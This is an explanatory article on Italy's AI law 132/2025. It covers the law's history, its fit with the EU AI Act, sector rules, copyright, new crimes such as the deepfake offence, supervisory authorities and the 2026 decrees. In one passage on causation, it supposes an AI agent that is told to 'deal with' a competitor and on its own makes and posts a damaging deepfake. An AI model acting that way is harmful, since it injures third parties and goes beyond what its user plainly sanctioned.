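# Italy's artificial intelligence law (Law 132/2025) and the response of Italian researchers

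## How Italy came to write its own AI law, 2024 to September 2025

Law 132 of 23 September 2025 ("the law") is Italy's law on artificial intelligence and has been in force since 10 October 2025. Its 28 articles set principles for the use of AI, add rules for fields such as health care, work and the courts, create new crimes, name two government agencies as national AI authorities and authorise up to €1 billion of venture investment. They leave much of the detail to later government decrees. Italian researchers, including the scholarly association AIxIA (Associazione Italiana per l'Intelligenza Artificiale), asked for changes to the bill and have criticised parts of the final law.

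### The AI Act and what it leaves to the states

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of 13 June 2024, already covered most of the subject. Like all EU regulations, it binds people and companies in every member state directly, without a national act to bring it into force. It sorts AI by risk, banning a few practices, such as social scoring, and placing heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a school place or a visa. It also requires providers to make AI-generated content detectable, and has a separate chapter for general-purpose models, the large models behind chatbots.

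The Act leaves member states mostly administrative work. Each must name at least one notifying authority, which approves and monitors the organisations that check whether AI systems follow the rules. Each must also name at least one market surveillance authority, which inspects systems on sale or in use and penalises breaches. States must also write national rules on penalties, within the Act's limits, and each must set up a regulatory sandbox, a supervised environment in which companies test systems before selling them. The Act does not cover military, defence or national-security uses, and it creates no crimes.

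The EU's AI Act takes effect in stages, as the EU-law scholar Camilla Burelli explains in *Commento all'art. 1* (2026), a commentary on the Italian law. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and the chapters on general-purpose models, national authorities and penalties since 2 August 2025. Under the Act as adopted, most of the remaining rules would apply from 2 August 2026, and those for high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety law from 2 August 2027. The core of the Act therefore did not yet apply when the Italian parliament took its final vote. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products.

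### Delegations and legislative decrees

Under the Italian constitution, parliament makes the laws, but it may lend that power to the government on a defined subject, for a limited time and within stated criteria. The clause that lends the power is called a delegation. The government then writes a legislative decree, which has the same force as a law passed by parliament. A decree that breaks the criteria can be challenged in the Constitutional Court.

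Article 24 of the law contains two delegations to the government, each with a deadline of twelve months from entry into force. Senato della Repubblica's *Resoconto stenografico* (2025), the verbatim record of the last debate, includes their text. One lets the government adapt Italian law to the AI Act, after hearing the parliamentary committees, the joint conference of state, regions and municipalities, and the Garante, Italy's independent data protection authority. The other covers the unlawful building and use of AI, including new offences for people who endanger life or state security by neglecting safety measures. For this delegation, the committees have sixty days to give an opinion, after which the government may go ahead without one. If the sixty days end in the last month before the deadline, or after it, the government gets sixty more days. Article 16 contains a further delegation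 on the data, algorithms and mathematical methods used to train AI.

Tight criteria matter most when the government is given power to set punishments. In March 2025 the Senate's justice committee noted that, under constitutional case law, parliament must set the type of penalty and its maximum when it delegates criminal lawmaking to the government. The committee asked for a second look at a criterion that let the government depart from the ordinary limits on sanctions, but the criterion is still in Article 24. In November 2024 the same committee had suggested that parliament take the criminal provisions out of the bill and study them separately, but parliament did not do so.

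### From bill to law

The cabinet approved the bill on 23 April 2024, and Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni and the justice minister, Carlo Nordio, presented it to the Senate on 20 May. It spent ten months there, mostly before two joint committees, until the Senate passed it on 20 March 2025. The Chamber of Deputies approved an amended text on 25 June by 136 votes to 94, with 5 abstentions, according to *DDL sull'intelligenza artificiale* (2025), a dossier by the main opposition party, Partito Democratico.

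Both houses must pass the same text, so the bill returned to the Senate. At this third reading, senators could debate and vote only on the Chamber's changes and on the bill as a whole. On 17 September 2025 they rejected every opposition amendment and motion put to a vote, then passed the law by 77 votes to 55, with 2 abstentions. Cruciani (2025) reported this count in the next day's press, in *Intelligenza artificiale, sì alla legge. C'è un miliardo*.

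### The Commission's objections

EU review of the draft caused part of the delay. A 2015 EU directive requires member states to send the Commission any draft technical rules or rules on online services, and wait at least three months before adopting them. If the Commission sees a conflict with EU law, it replies with a "detailed opinion". Italy received one in early November 2024.

Accounts differ on how much of the bill the Commission's opinion covered. Burelli (2025), in *Ancora sul "ddl intelligenza artificiale"*, relied on a parliamentary record and took the opinion to concern only two provisions, the clause on public purchasing in Article 5 and the labelling rules in Article 23. The Senate's committee on EU policy listed comments on many more in its summary, which appears in Senato della Repubblica's *Disposizioni e delega al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025), the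 committees' file on the bill. Both are probably right, since the directive covers only certain kinds of rule and the Commission could add remarks on the rest. The table uses the draft's article numbers, several of which later changed.

| Draft article | What the Commission wanted | What parliament did |
|---|---|---|
| 1, aims | A specific reference to the AI Act | Replaced a general duty to respect EU law with a duty to read and apply the law in line with the AI Act |
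| 2, definitions | References to the Act's definitions, not new ones | Did so for "AI system" and "AI model"; kept its own definition of "data" |
| 5, public purchasing | A clear meaning for "critical" data, confined to national security | Wrote "strategic" instead, without defining it |
| 7, health care | A duty to tell patients that AI is in use, and no more | Cut the duties to explain its benefits and its decision logic |
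| 12, professions | No limits on AI that is not high-risk | Kept the rule that professionals may use AI only for supporting tasks |
| 14, courts | Room for the court uses that the Act permits | Removed the closed list of permitted uses and reserved decisions to the judge |
| 18 and 22, authorities | The independence that EU law demands of data protection bodies in policing and justice | Kept two government agencies |
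| 22, unlawful uses | Regard for the Act's own provisions on penalties | Kept the delegation in other words |
| 23, labelling | No overlap with the Act's transparency duties | Dropped both the compulsory "IA" mark and the duties on video platforms |

Parliament also added a general safeguard in Article 3(5), which provides that the law creates no obligations for AI systems and general-purpose models beyond those in the AI Act. Senato della Repubblica's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025), which sets the texts of the two houses side by side, shows that the clause was already in place at the Senate's first vote.

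Italy conceded on definitions, patients and labels but kept its agencies and its rule for the professions. That rule is hard to reconcile with Article 3(5), because it allows professionals such as lawyers and engineers to use AI only in support of their own work, whatever the tool's risk class, and the AI Act contains no such limit. One could argue that the rule restricts the professional rather than the system, but the Commission's objection suggests that it would not accept this argument. The definitions borrowed from the AI Act also have a flaw. The Act defines only general-purpose models, so the law's term "AI models" seems to exclude smaller specialised ones.

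Burelli's deeper objection is that the law repeats the Act. The Court of Justice has long forbidden states to copy a regulation into national law in a way that hides where the rule comes from. Someone who thinks a right comes from Law 132, rather than from the EU, may not try to invoke it against a contrary Italian rule, even though EU law allows this. In her commentary, Burelli finds that Article 1 largely restates the Act's aims, and that even the instruction to follow the Act is superfluous, because the Act already binds Italy. She grants that, because of this instruction, later changes to the Act automatically affect how the Italian law is read.

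### The deleted server clause

The fiercest argument of the third reading was about a paragraph that had been removed from the bill. Article 6(2), as the Senate passed it in March 2025, required AI systems for public-sector use to run on servers in Italy, except for military operations abroad. Its stated purpose was the sovereignty and security of citizens' sensitive data. Senators had added it during their examination of the bill.

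The Democratic Party had proposed limiting the duty to strategic data. The majority refused, and Lucio Malan, who leads the senators of Meloni's party, defended the wider version as a deliberate choice. Three months later the Chamber deleted the whole paragraph. Alessio Butti, the under-secretary for digital innovation who steered the bill, told the Senate committees on 16 July that all parties in the Chamber had supported the deletion and that it made the text clearer, according to the minutes (Senato della Repubblica, 2025).

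In a motion tabled for that examination, the Democrats called the deletion fortunate because the duty would have made every supplier of public-sector AI use Italian clouds, at a cost many small firms could not bear. By September the Democratic senator Lorenzo Basso was complaining that the majority had gone from protecting all data to protecting none. The two positions are compatible because the party had wanted a narrow version of the duty throughout. Its last attempt to get the government to consider one failed on the day of the final vote.

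Basso's "none" is a slight overstatement, because Article 5 still steers public purchasing platforms towards letting buyers favour suppliers who keep strategic data, and the backup centres for it, in Italy. The draft had said that buyers should favour these suppliers, and Burelli was concerned that this preference for Italian data centres might breach the EU's free-movement rules. A flat requirement would have been even harder to defend, though Butti did not give this as the reason for dropping it.

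### The case for a national law and the case against this one

The government mainly argued that the AI Act leaves some areas uncovered. Butti told Cruciani that the Italian law sets out principles sector by sector and adds rules on defence, security and criminal liability, where the EU has no competence. Alberto Barachini, the under-secretary for publishing, spoke of an "Italian way" and gave the new deepfake offence as an example. In the Senate, speakers for the majority added that the law fits with European rules without adding further layers of regulation.

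The argument holds for crime. The AI Act provides for administrative penalties, so prison terms for harmful deepfakes had to come from national law. Julia Unterberger, a South Tyrolean senator, called the deepfake offence an important step, although she found the bill vague and criticised it for not addressing energy use. The argument is weak on defence, because Article 6 excludes the intelligence services, the armed forces and the cybersecurity agency's national-security work from the law. They must still respect fundamental rights and the democratic process, and separate regulations set the remaining rules. Enrico Borghi of the centrist party Italia Viva attacked this gap.

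Four opposition parties (the Democrats, the Five Star Movement, the Greens and Left, and Italia Viva) announced that they would vote against the bill. They complained that it did too little, though few of their speakers objected to having a law.

Senators argued first about money. Article 27 forbids new costs to the public budget, apart from one small item, and the €1 billion comes from a venture-capital fund that already existed. Senators on both sides cited figures for foreign spending that cannot all be right. Senato della Repubblica records China's spending as €200 billion in one speech and €11 billion in another, and France's as €100 billion and "over 10". The opposition had better evidence about Italy itself. Susanna Camusso, a Democrat and former trade-union leader, cited figures from the national economic council CNEL showing that only 4.7% of Italian firms with more than ten employees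 invest in AI and about a quarter pay for training in digital technology. She argued that a law without money for training would not change those figures.

Partito Democratico said the bill did nothing to protect workers and gave no effective defence to authors whose work is used to train commercial models. It also wanted one independent authority in place of government agencies. Orfeo Mazzella of the Five Star Movement objected to the use of delegation, since each delegation moves a decision from parliament to the cabinet. Marco Lombardo, of the small liberal party Azione, was more worried about time. He said companies were waiting for the decrees to learn what they could do, and parliament had needed more than a year just for the principles. In July, Butti had replied to such complaints that the bill was a starting point and that further measures would deal with work and welfare.

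### In what sense the law is "first"

Law 132 was the first general framework law on AI in an EU member state. Commentators often call it the first national AI law in the European Union, but Denmark passed an act in May 2025, four months before Italy's final vote. The Danish act only puts the EU's AI Act into effect, by naming the authorities and giving them their powers. Italy's law contains its own principles for doctors and courts, new crimes and an investment programme. Outside the EU, South Korea's parliament had passed a framework law in December 2024.

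Burelli doubts that a national parliament should anticipate choices that the EU has yet to finish making, and suspects that the subject's appeal to the media explains some of the hurry to legislate. Although Italy legislated early, it was late on the one task with a European deadline. States had to have their authorities in place by 2 August 2025, and the law that names Italy's came into force ten weeks later. The Senate's committee on EU policy had foreseen the problem and in November 2024 proposed cutting the deadline for the decrees from twelve months to three, but Parliament kept the twelve.

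## What the law says: principles, sectors and crimes

### Principles and the "no new obligations" clause

Article 3 of the text that the Senato della Repubblica approved on 17 September 2025 sets out the principles for AI in Italy. Everyone who researches, develops or uses AI must respect constitutional rights, EU law and values that include transparency, data protection, non-discrimination and sustainability. Developers must use data and processes that are correct, reliable and suited to the sector. Systems must be explainable and allow human decision-making and oversight. The article also protects democratic debate from unlawful interference, makes cybersecurity an "essential precondition" and guarantees people with disabilities full access to AI.

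Paragraph 5 removes much of this list's force because it prevents the law from creating obligations for AI systems and general-purpose models beyond those in the AI Act. For example, Article 3(3) seems to require human oversight of every AI system, but the AI Act requires it only for high-risk ones. A company that sells software for writing restaurant menus, which is not high-risk, therefore has no oversight duty under either law. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants already has that duty under the AI Act, and Article 3 adds nothing further.

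The principles can still help a judge interpret an unclear provision elsewhere in the law. The effect of the promise to people with disabilities is less clear. If it binds companies, it looks like a new obligation, but if it binds only the state, Article 27 gives the state no new money to keep it. *Il ddl AI è legge* (Resta and Riccio, 2025), a comment by two professors of comparative law from the day after the vote, describes the first four articles as statements of intent or repetitions of the AI Act, with a few new rules of doubtful effect.

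The tension between Article 3(5) and the limit on professionals also affects the duties that later articles place on employers and officials. Burelli (2026), in *Le definizioni nella legge italiana*, quotes a parliamentary briefing according to which the law is not meant to add compliance work for providers and models. On that view, Article 3(5) protects the makers of AI and leaves in place the duties on professionals, employers and officials. This is probably the better reading, since parliament would hardly write a duty into Article 13 after cancelling it in Article 3. Its weakness is that the AI Act also regulates organisations that use AI in their work, so a new duty on users still adds to it.

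Burelli also objects to Article 2, which defines "data" as any digital representation of acts, facts or information. The AI Act uses narrower terms, such as "training data", and takes its definition of personal data from the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation. But the criminal-law scholar Picotti, in *I contenuti penali della legge sull'intelligenza artificiale*, traces the Italian definition almost word for word to the EU's Data Governance Act of 2022. That makes a clash with EU law less likely, although companies still have to reconcile several definitions.

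### Children, public purchasing and national security

Under Article 4, a child under 14 needs a parent's consent to use AI technologies and to have their personal data processed as a result. Teenagers from 14 to 17 can consent to the data processing themselves if the information about it is easy to find and understand. Data protection law already set an age limit for consent to online services, but the condition on access to AI is new. Resta and Riccio expect this condition to remain a statement of principle because so many everyday products now contain AI. Read literally, it could cover a phone's camera or keyboard. Article 4 does not specify how to check ages or set a penalty of its own.

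Article 5 lets public buyers prefer suppliers who keep strategic data in Italian data centres, which is all that remains of the plan to keep public-sector AI in Italy. Buyers can also favour models with high standards of security and of transparency about training. Resta and Riccio treat the data-centre preference as compulsory, but the article only permits it, within the limits of competition law and the principles of non-discrimination and proportionality.

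They are less worried than Burelli about EU free-movement rules. A 2018 EU regulation forbids states from requiring that non-personal data stay in their own territory, unless the restriction is justified by public security and proportionate. Whether Italy can use this exception depends on what counts as "strategic" data, which the Italian law does not define. A ministry could plausibly invoke public security for data on the power grid, but it would struggle to do so for school canteen records.

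Article 6 excludes national security and defence activities from the law, including police action against certain crimes when its purpose is national security. All the excluded bodies must still comply with Article 3(4), the paragraph on democratic life. Resta and Riccio find the exclusion consistent with the AI Act, but they would have liked the special data protection rules for the secret services to apply to this police work too.

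### Who decides and who must be told

Articles 7, 11, 13, 14 and 15 cover settings where AI can affect a person's health, job or rights. They differ on who makes the decision and who must be informed about the AI.

| Field | Who decides | Who must be told |
|---|---|---|
| Health care (Art. 7) | The doctor, with AI as support | The patient, that AI is in use |
| Work (Art. 11) | No rule | The worker, in the cases set by a decree of 1997 |
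| Professions (Art. 13) | The professional, whose own intellectual work must prevail | The client, about the systems in use, in clear, simple and full terms |
| Public administration (Art. 14) | The official, who alone bears responsibility | People affected must be able to learn how the AI works and trace its use |
| Courts (Art. 15) | The judge, on law, facts, evidence and rulings | No rule |

For doctors, the rule largely confirms existing practice. Article 10 creates a national AI platform for health care, run by the public agency AGENAS, but the platform will give doctors only "non-binding suggestions". Patients have a right to know that AI is in use, but Article 7 gives them no right to know how the AI reached a suggestion. Article 7 also sets no penalty, though Picotti points out that sector rules like this one can matter indirectly in criminal cases. If a patient dies after a doctor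 follows a wrong suggestion without checking it, Article 7 could help a court decide whether the doctor was negligent.

The law gives workers the least protection. Employers must tell them about AI only in the cases listed in the 1997 decree, which was amended in 2023 to cover fully automated systems used in hiring, managing, monitoring or dismissing people. If a manager approves the software's ranking, the company could argue that its system is not fully automated. Article 11 forbids discrimination and requires AI at work to be safe, reliable and transparent, but unlike the other four articles it does not reserve any decision for a person. Workers must rely instead on the GDPR, which restricts decisions made by a machine alone.

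The rule for professionals is stricter as written but hard to apply. It limits AI to supporting tasks and also requires the professional's own intellectual work to prevail. Suppose a chatbot drafts a forty-page contract in a minute and a lawyer spends three hours correcting it. The lawyer's work prevails if measured by hours but not by pages, and Article 13 does not specify which measure counts. The duty to inform the client is clearer. It also goes further than the AI Act, which has no general rule requiring lawyers to tell clients when they use AI for research or drafting.

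*Avvocato cita 4 sentenze inventate dall'AI* (Dosi, 2026) reported that a court in Syracuse had ruled against a lawyer who cited four judgments of Italy's highest court that an AI system had made up. The case illustrates the danger Article 13 is meant to address, but a lawyer's ordinary duty to check citations would also cover it.

Article 14 makes the official solely responsible for any decision in which AI played a part. Public bodies must train their staff to use AI responsibly and pay for the training from existing budgets. Under Article 15, only the judge may decide what the law means and assess the facts and evidence. The justice ministry regulates the use of AI for organising court work, and any test or use of AI in the ordinary courts needs the ministry's authorisation until the AI Act is fully in force. The difficult cases are those where AI supports a decision and also shapes it.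 A judge who reads an AI summary of 2,000 pages of evidence still makes the ruling, but the software has selected which facts the judge sees. Article 15 does not require the judge to tell the parties that AI was used.

### Health data for research

Medical AI needs patient records in large numbers, and asking every former patient for a new consent is slow and often impossible. Article 8 removes that step for three groups:

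- public bodies and private non-profit organisations;
- the research hospitals known as IRCCS;
- private companies in the health sector, but only within research projects in which one of the others takes part.

The article declares their research on medical AI to be of "significant public interest", one of the grounds on which the GDPR allows the use of health data. For this research, these groups may reuse personal data that does not include direct identifiers such as names. They need no further consent where the law originally required it, and a general notice on their website is enough to inform patients. An exception applies when researchers cannot avoid knowing who the patients are, or need to know to protect the patients' health.

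A company that wants ten years of hospital scans to train a tumour detector therefore cannot rely on Article 8 alone, but it can join a project with a public hospital. The partners remove the names, publish the notice and send the Garante a file covering security measures, the assessment of risks to patients and any outside firms that will process the data. The Garante then has thirty days to block the project. If it does nothing, the work may begin, but this does not confirm that the project is lawful, and the Garante can still inspect, stop or penalise it later.

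Resta and Riccio accept the aim but think the safeguards are weak. The article does not specify exactly which processing, data sources and researchers it covers. It does not list forbidden uses or give patients a right to opt out, although the EU's 2025 regulation on the European Health Data Space does both. Most former patients will also miss a notice on a hospital website, since they have little reason to visit it. The lack of an opt-out is the more serious gap, because a rare disease, a birth year and a small town may be enough to identify a person in data without names.

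Resta and Riccio also mention ethics committee approval as a condition. The published Article 8 does not include this condition, though other rules on medical research may still require such approval.

Another paragraph always permits researchers to process personal data in order to anonymise it, replace the identifiers with codes or create synthetic data, as long as they inform the people concerned. It allows the same for research on athletes' movements and performance in every form of sport. Resta and Riccio find it odd that the paragraph protects the commercial rights of competition organisers but doesn't mention those of the athletes, who may include children and amateurs.

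### Authorship and text mining

The first of Article 25's two changes to Italy's 1941 copyright law inserts the word "human", so that the law protects works of the human intellect. A work made with the help of AI qualifies if it results from the author's own intellectual work. An earlier version of the bill, quoted by Resta and Riccio, required a human contribution that was "creative, relevant and demonstrable". The final wording drops this test and leaves courts to decide how much an author must do. A novelist who uses AI to correct a manuscript is clearly the author, while someone who types one line and publishes the resulting story probably is not. The law doesn't settle the cases in between. The change is smaller than it looks, because the EU's Court of Justice had already tied originality to human intellectual creation.

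The second change concerns text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of text, images or sound, on which AI training depends. A new Article 70-septies allows such mining for AI, including generative AI, on works that the user can lawfully access, under two exceptions that Italy adopted from an EU directive in 2021. One lets research organisations and cultural institutions mine works for scientific research. The other lets anyone, including companies, mine works unless the rights holder has opted out in a machine-readable form.

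Resta and Riccio see the opt-out as the weak point. It has no agreed technical standards, so publishers cannot be sure that their refusals will work, and developers cannot be sure that they have found every refusal. Resta and Riccio think the Italian law could have set standards.

Article 26 adds a fine of €51 to €2,065 for mining that breaks these rules. Picotti calls the fine laughable given the interests at stake, and it is negligible for a large AI company. Picotti also regrets that parliament dealt only with copyright. Training data scraped from the web often contains personal data too. The Garante has twice found such collection unlawful, yet the law creates no clear legal basis for it and sets no rules on when it is acceptable.

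### New crimes and heavier penalties

The rest of Article 26 changes the criminal law in five places. The table compares prison terms with and without AI.

| Offence | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Any crime, if AI made it more insidious, harder to defend against or more harmful | Ordinary penalty | Up to one third more |
| Deceiving people in the exercise of political rights, such as voting | 1 to 5 years | 2 to 6 years |
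| Spreading a harmful deepfake | No specific offence | 1 to 5 years |
| Market rigging (Art. 2637, civil code) | 1 to 5 years | 2 to 7 years |
| Market manipulation (Art. 185, finance code) | 2 to 12 years | 2 to 7 years, and a fine of €25,000 to €6 million |

The last row shows a mistake by Parliament, which wanted a heavier penalty for people who manipulate regulated markets with AI. An act of 2005 had already raised the ordinary maximum to twelve years, so the new "aggravated" maximum is five years lower. Picotti argues, relying on a 2023 judgment of the highest court in a similar case, that the new provision also repeals the 2005 increase, which would lower the maximum for people who manipulate markets without AI too.

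Even without the mistake, the two market provisions would be too broad. They apply whenever someone uses AI, which trading firms do routinely and lawfully, so almost any manipulation on a modern exchange would count as aggravated. Under the general rules on aggravating circumstances, negligence is enough, so traders could face the higher penalty range without intending their software to play any part in the crime.

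The general aggravating circumstance is more selective, since the prosecution must prove that AI was an "insidious means", hindered the defence or made the consequences worse. Picotti objects that the criminal code already has circumstances for the last two, and that deception is already part of the definition of fraud. The courts will also have to decide what "insidious" means. It could be enough that the victim did not know AI was involved, or the prosecution might have to show that the system was capable of deceiving.

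### A cloned voice under Article 612-quater

Article 612-quater of the criminal code makes it a crime to cause a person unjust damage by passing on, publishing or otherwise spreading deepfakes without that person's consent. The offence covers images, videos or voices that AI has falsified or altered and that can deceive people about their authenticity.

Suppose a man clones the voice of Anna, who owns a small catering firm. To ruin her business, he sends her largest client a fake voice message in which she boasts of using spoiled food. The client believes it and cancels the contract.

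1. **A falsified or altered voice.** Anna never spoke these words, so he altered no genuine recording. Picotti argues that "falsified" also covers entirely new content, because otherwise the word would add nothing to "altered".
2. **Made with AI.** The law borrows the AI Act's broad definition, which covers voice-cloning software. A human impressionist would fall outside the offence.
3. **Able to deceive.** The test applies to the message itself, whatever the quality of the software, and Picotti measures it by the ordinary judgement of those who receive it. The client took the voice for Anna's, which is good evidence.
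4. **Passed on.** The man sent the message to one person. That can be enough, according to Rinaldini (2026), in *Intelligenza artificiale*, an article in an Italian criminal-law journal.
5. **Without consent.** Anna did not agree. Lack of consent is part of the offence, so the man must also have known of it.
6. **Unjust damage.** Anna lost a contract because of the message. Picotti would accept damage that is not financial, provided that it breaches some legal rule.
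7. **Intent.** The man wanted to ruin Anna's business. Carelessness would not be enough.

The prosecutor normally needs a complaint from the victim. No complaint is needed when the case is linked to a crime that can be prosecuted without one, when the victim is incapable because of age or illness, or when a public authority is targeted because of its functions.

The offence may not apply if one of these facts changes. If the cloned Anna says that she cooks only for dragons, nobody could take the message for real, so the third element is missing. If Anna agreed to the sending of the message as a joke between friends, the fifth is missing. Her agreement has to cover the spreading, so it would not be enough that she once let the man clone her voice. If the man keeps the recording on his phone and never shares it, the fourth element is missing, because Article 612-quater does not punish making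 a deepfake. If the client calls Anna and keeps the contract, the man has spread a convincing fake but may have caused no damage. At most, the general rules on attempted crimes might then apply.

It is less clear who the victim is when the fake harms somebody else. Suppose a clone of Anna's voice asks the client to pay an invoice into the man's account. The client loses the money, but the voice is Anna's. Most readers would take the missing consent to be Anna's, and Rinaldini writes of the consent of the person concerned. Picotti focuses on the people who receive the fake, and says the offence protects a new right not to be deceived or adversely influenced by AI. On that view, the client can file a complaint as the person who suffered the damage. Earlier commentators thought the offence protected reputation and privacy, which suggests that Anna is the victim. Either way, the client could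 report an ordinary fraud.

Picotti objects mainly to the offence's requirement of damage. The related 2019 offence of sharing real sexual images without consent is complete once someone spreads the material. A 2024 EU directive on violence against women requires states to punish the spreading of sexual deepfakes that are likely to cause serious harm, whether or not the harm follows. Picotti therefore expects that parliament may have to amend Article 612-quater, and suggests that until then judges read "damage" very broadly, or even presume it from how fast material spreads online. A presumption would help victims of sexual deepfakes, but it would nearly remove a condition that parliament wrote into a criminal provision.

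Picotti also worries about proving that a person caused the damage when an autonomous system acted between the person's decision and the harm. The difficulty is small in Anna's case, because the man chose the words and sent the message himself. It would be greater if he had told an AI agent to "deal with" a competitor and the agent had made and posted the fake on its own.

The broadest objection is to the law's reliance on prison. Picotti thinks criminal law should be the last resort in governing AI and doubts that heavier penalties will do much against election manipulation, which may come from abroad. Picotti still defends the deepfake offence (Article 612-quater), because it protects an interest that older offences did not fully cover, and the 2019 offence does not mention falsified content. Rinaldini stresses that the new offence applies only if the content can deceive and real damage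 follows. A government decree of 2026 extends liability for the offence to companies. Both scholars base their interpretations of Article 612-quater on its wording and on older offences, not on court rulings about it. The Syracuse judgment concerned a lawyer's invented citations, not deepfakes.

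## Putting the law into effect: authorities, money and the decrees of 2026

Law 132 named the bodies that supervise AI in Italy but left their detailed powers to later decrees and gave them no new money. The government granted those powers a year later in two legislative decrees, which also created a crime for unsafe AI, let the police use live facial recognition and made it easier to claim damages.

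### Who supervises what

Article 20 divides the main work between two agencies. AgID (Agenzia per l'Italia Digitale), the government's digital agency, is the notifying authority for the organisations that certify AI systems. ACN (Agenzia per la Cybersicurezza Nazionale), the national cybersecurity agency, is the market surveillance authority and Italy's single contact point for the EU. In finance, the market surveillance authorities are the Bank of Italy, the stock-market regulator CONSOB and the insurance regulator IVASS.

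Decree 179 of 2026 gave part of the supervision to the Garante, the data protection authority. According to Cristina Mingo's article *L'attuazione italiana dell'AI Act* (Studio Cataldi, November 2026), this part covers the areas that Article 74(8) of the AI Act treats as most sensitive for civil rights, including biometrics, emotion recognition and justice. Which authority supervises a system therefore depends on who uses it and for what.

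| High-risk system | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| Software that ranks job applicants | ACN |
| Software with which a bank decides on loans | Bank of Italy |
| Software with which an insurer prices health policies | IVASS |
| Facial recognition with which police search recorded video | Garante |

None of these bodies supervises the providers of general-purpose models, because the AI Act gives that task to the European Commission.

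AgID and ACN also run the regulatory sandboxes together. They must consult the defence ministry on systems with both civilian and military uses, and the justice ministry on systems for the courts. A committee in the prime minister's office coordinates the two agencies. Article 20 gives seats to their directors general and the head of the government's digital department, but not to the Garante. The heads of the finance regulators join the committee when it discusses their field.

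### The dispute over independence

Critics object that both agencies answer to the government. The prime minister appoints and can dismiss ACN's director general, and the prime minister or a delegated minister supervises AgID. Article 70 of the AI Act requires national authorities to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". The Commission raised the issue when it reviewed Italy's draft law, and the Democratic Party wanted a single independent authority.

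The government's best defence also rests on the wording of Article 70, which describes how an authority must act but does not require it to be legally separate from the government, whereas the GDPR requires this of data protection authorities. Spain, for example, has an AI supervisory agency attached to a ministry. In the final Senate debate, a supporter of the bill argued instead that Article 20 leaves the powers of the Garante and the communications authority AGCOM intact. This argument is weaker because the Garante's ordinary powers concern personal data, so they would not allow it to check whether, for example, software that controls a power grid is safe.

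The AI Act has stricter rules on who can supervise high-risk AI in policing, migration, justice and elections. Article 74(8) requires the supervisor to be a data protection authority or a body with the same guarantees of independence, which ACN does not have. Decree 179 gives these areas to the Garante. This largely meets the part of the Commission's objection with the strongest legal basis, which parliament had not addressed in 2025.

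The objection remains strong where the state uses AI in other areas. Suppose a ministry uses software to decide who receives a housing benefit. The AI Act classes such software as high-risk, and ACN would have to inspect it. The agency's head would then be investigating a ministry of the government that can dismiss them.

ACN also has ties to the companies it supervises. The law requires it to promote AI for cybersecurity and allows it to form partnerships with private firms. With the prime minister's permission, it can also take part in companies and consortia alongside them. Article 23 gives it a place on the governing bodies of the state's AI investment funds. A start-up could therefore receive money from a fund that ACN helps to govern and later face an ACN inspection. None of the articles that create these roles requires ACN to keep the roles separate.

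### The €1 billion fund and the ban on new costs

Article 23 authorises up to €1 billion of investment in companies that work on AI, cybersecurity, quantum technology or telecommunications. The money comes from a venture capital support fund that parliament created in 2018. CDP Venture Capital, a fund manager controlled by the state lender Cassa Depositi e Prestiti, makes the investments. It can set up new funds or invest through ones it already manages.

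In return, the state receives a stake, either through shares (equity) or through instruments between a share and a loan, such as a loan that later converts into shares (quasi-equity). Two groups of companies operating in Italy qualify: innovative small and medium-sized firms, from the experimental stage to expansion, and companies of any size that could become "national technology champions". The ministry for enterprise must adapt the support fund's 2019 rules before the fund can invest in larger companies in the second group.

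The €1 billion is a ceiling, and Article 23 sets no minimum or timetable and reserves no share for AI, so the manager could lawfully put most of the money into 5G networks. The article also excludes universities and public research institutes, unless they create a company in which the state can invest.

This design follows from Article 27, the financial neutrality clause, which bans new public costs. An investment from an existing fund adds none, whereas a new programme of research grants would have needed an exception. The law's only exception is Article 21, which allows the foreign ministry to spend €300,000 a year in 2025 and 2026 on trials of AI in its services for citizens and businesses. The law's new spending therefore totals €600,000, or 0.06% of the figure in the headlines.

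The clause matters most for supervision. Article 24 repeats it for the decrees, so the government's *Relazione tecnica* (2026), the technical report on the June draft of Decree 179, foresees no new public cost. ACN must carry out inspections with staff and money it already has or that other laws provide. The AI Act requires states to give their authorities adequate funds and enough permanent staff with a thorough knowledge of AI, data protection and fundamental rights. Italy can comply with both the clause and the AI Act only if its agencies already have spare capacity or can move experts from other work.

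### From the June drafts to the final decrees

The cabinet gave its first approval to both drafts on 10 June 2026. The draft of Decree 160 reached parliament on 24 June, according to the Camera dei deputati's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026). The draft drew on both delegations in Article 24.

The other required opinions followed in July. On 14 July the Garante gave its view on the authorities' powers and on training, in *Parere su uno schema di decreto legislativo di adeguamento della normativa interna* (2026). On 20 July the joint conference of state, regions and municipalities considered the draft of Decree 160. Its opinion, Conferenza Unificata's *Parere, ai sensi dell'articolo 24, comma 1, della legge 23 settembre 2025* (2026), covers only Titles I and III of the draft, probably because Article 24 requires the conference's opinion on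 adapting Italian law to the AI Act but not on new crimes.

| | Decree 160 | Decree 179 |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 9 September 2026 | 7 October 2026 |
| In force | 30 September 2026 | 23 October 2026 |
| Main subjects | Police use, crimes, company liability, civil claims | Authorities, inspections, fines, training, work |

The government adopted Decree 179 three days before the law's twelve-month deadline of 10 October 2026. It did not need the sixty-day extension for either decree. Italy's detailed rules on inspections and fines came into force almost fifteen months after the European deadline of 2 August 2025. The AI Act as adopted also required every state to have a working sandbox by 2 August 2026, more than two months before Decree 179 took effect.

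Parliament and the other bodies consulted barely changed the size of Decree 179. The June draft had 53 articles and the final text has 54, according to Zazoom's *Intelligenza artificiale che cosa cambia con le nuove regole targate Ue* (2026), a summary of a newspaper report.

### Decree 160: facial recognition

The AI Act generally bans the police from identifying people in public places by live facial recognition or similar methods. Police may use these methods only to search for missing people and victims of kidnapping, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to act against a terrorist threat or an imminent danger to life, or to look for suspects in certain serious crimes. These exceptions apply only in states that allow them by national law.

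Italy has now made that choice in Decree 160, which permits real-time biometric identification if a judicial authority authorises it, according to NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale*. Padella (2026), in *AI Act all'italiana*, had criticised the June draft on this point, arguing that illegal surveillance already goes unpunished in Italy and that advanced tools without effective judicial control could restrict fundamental rights while appearing lawful.

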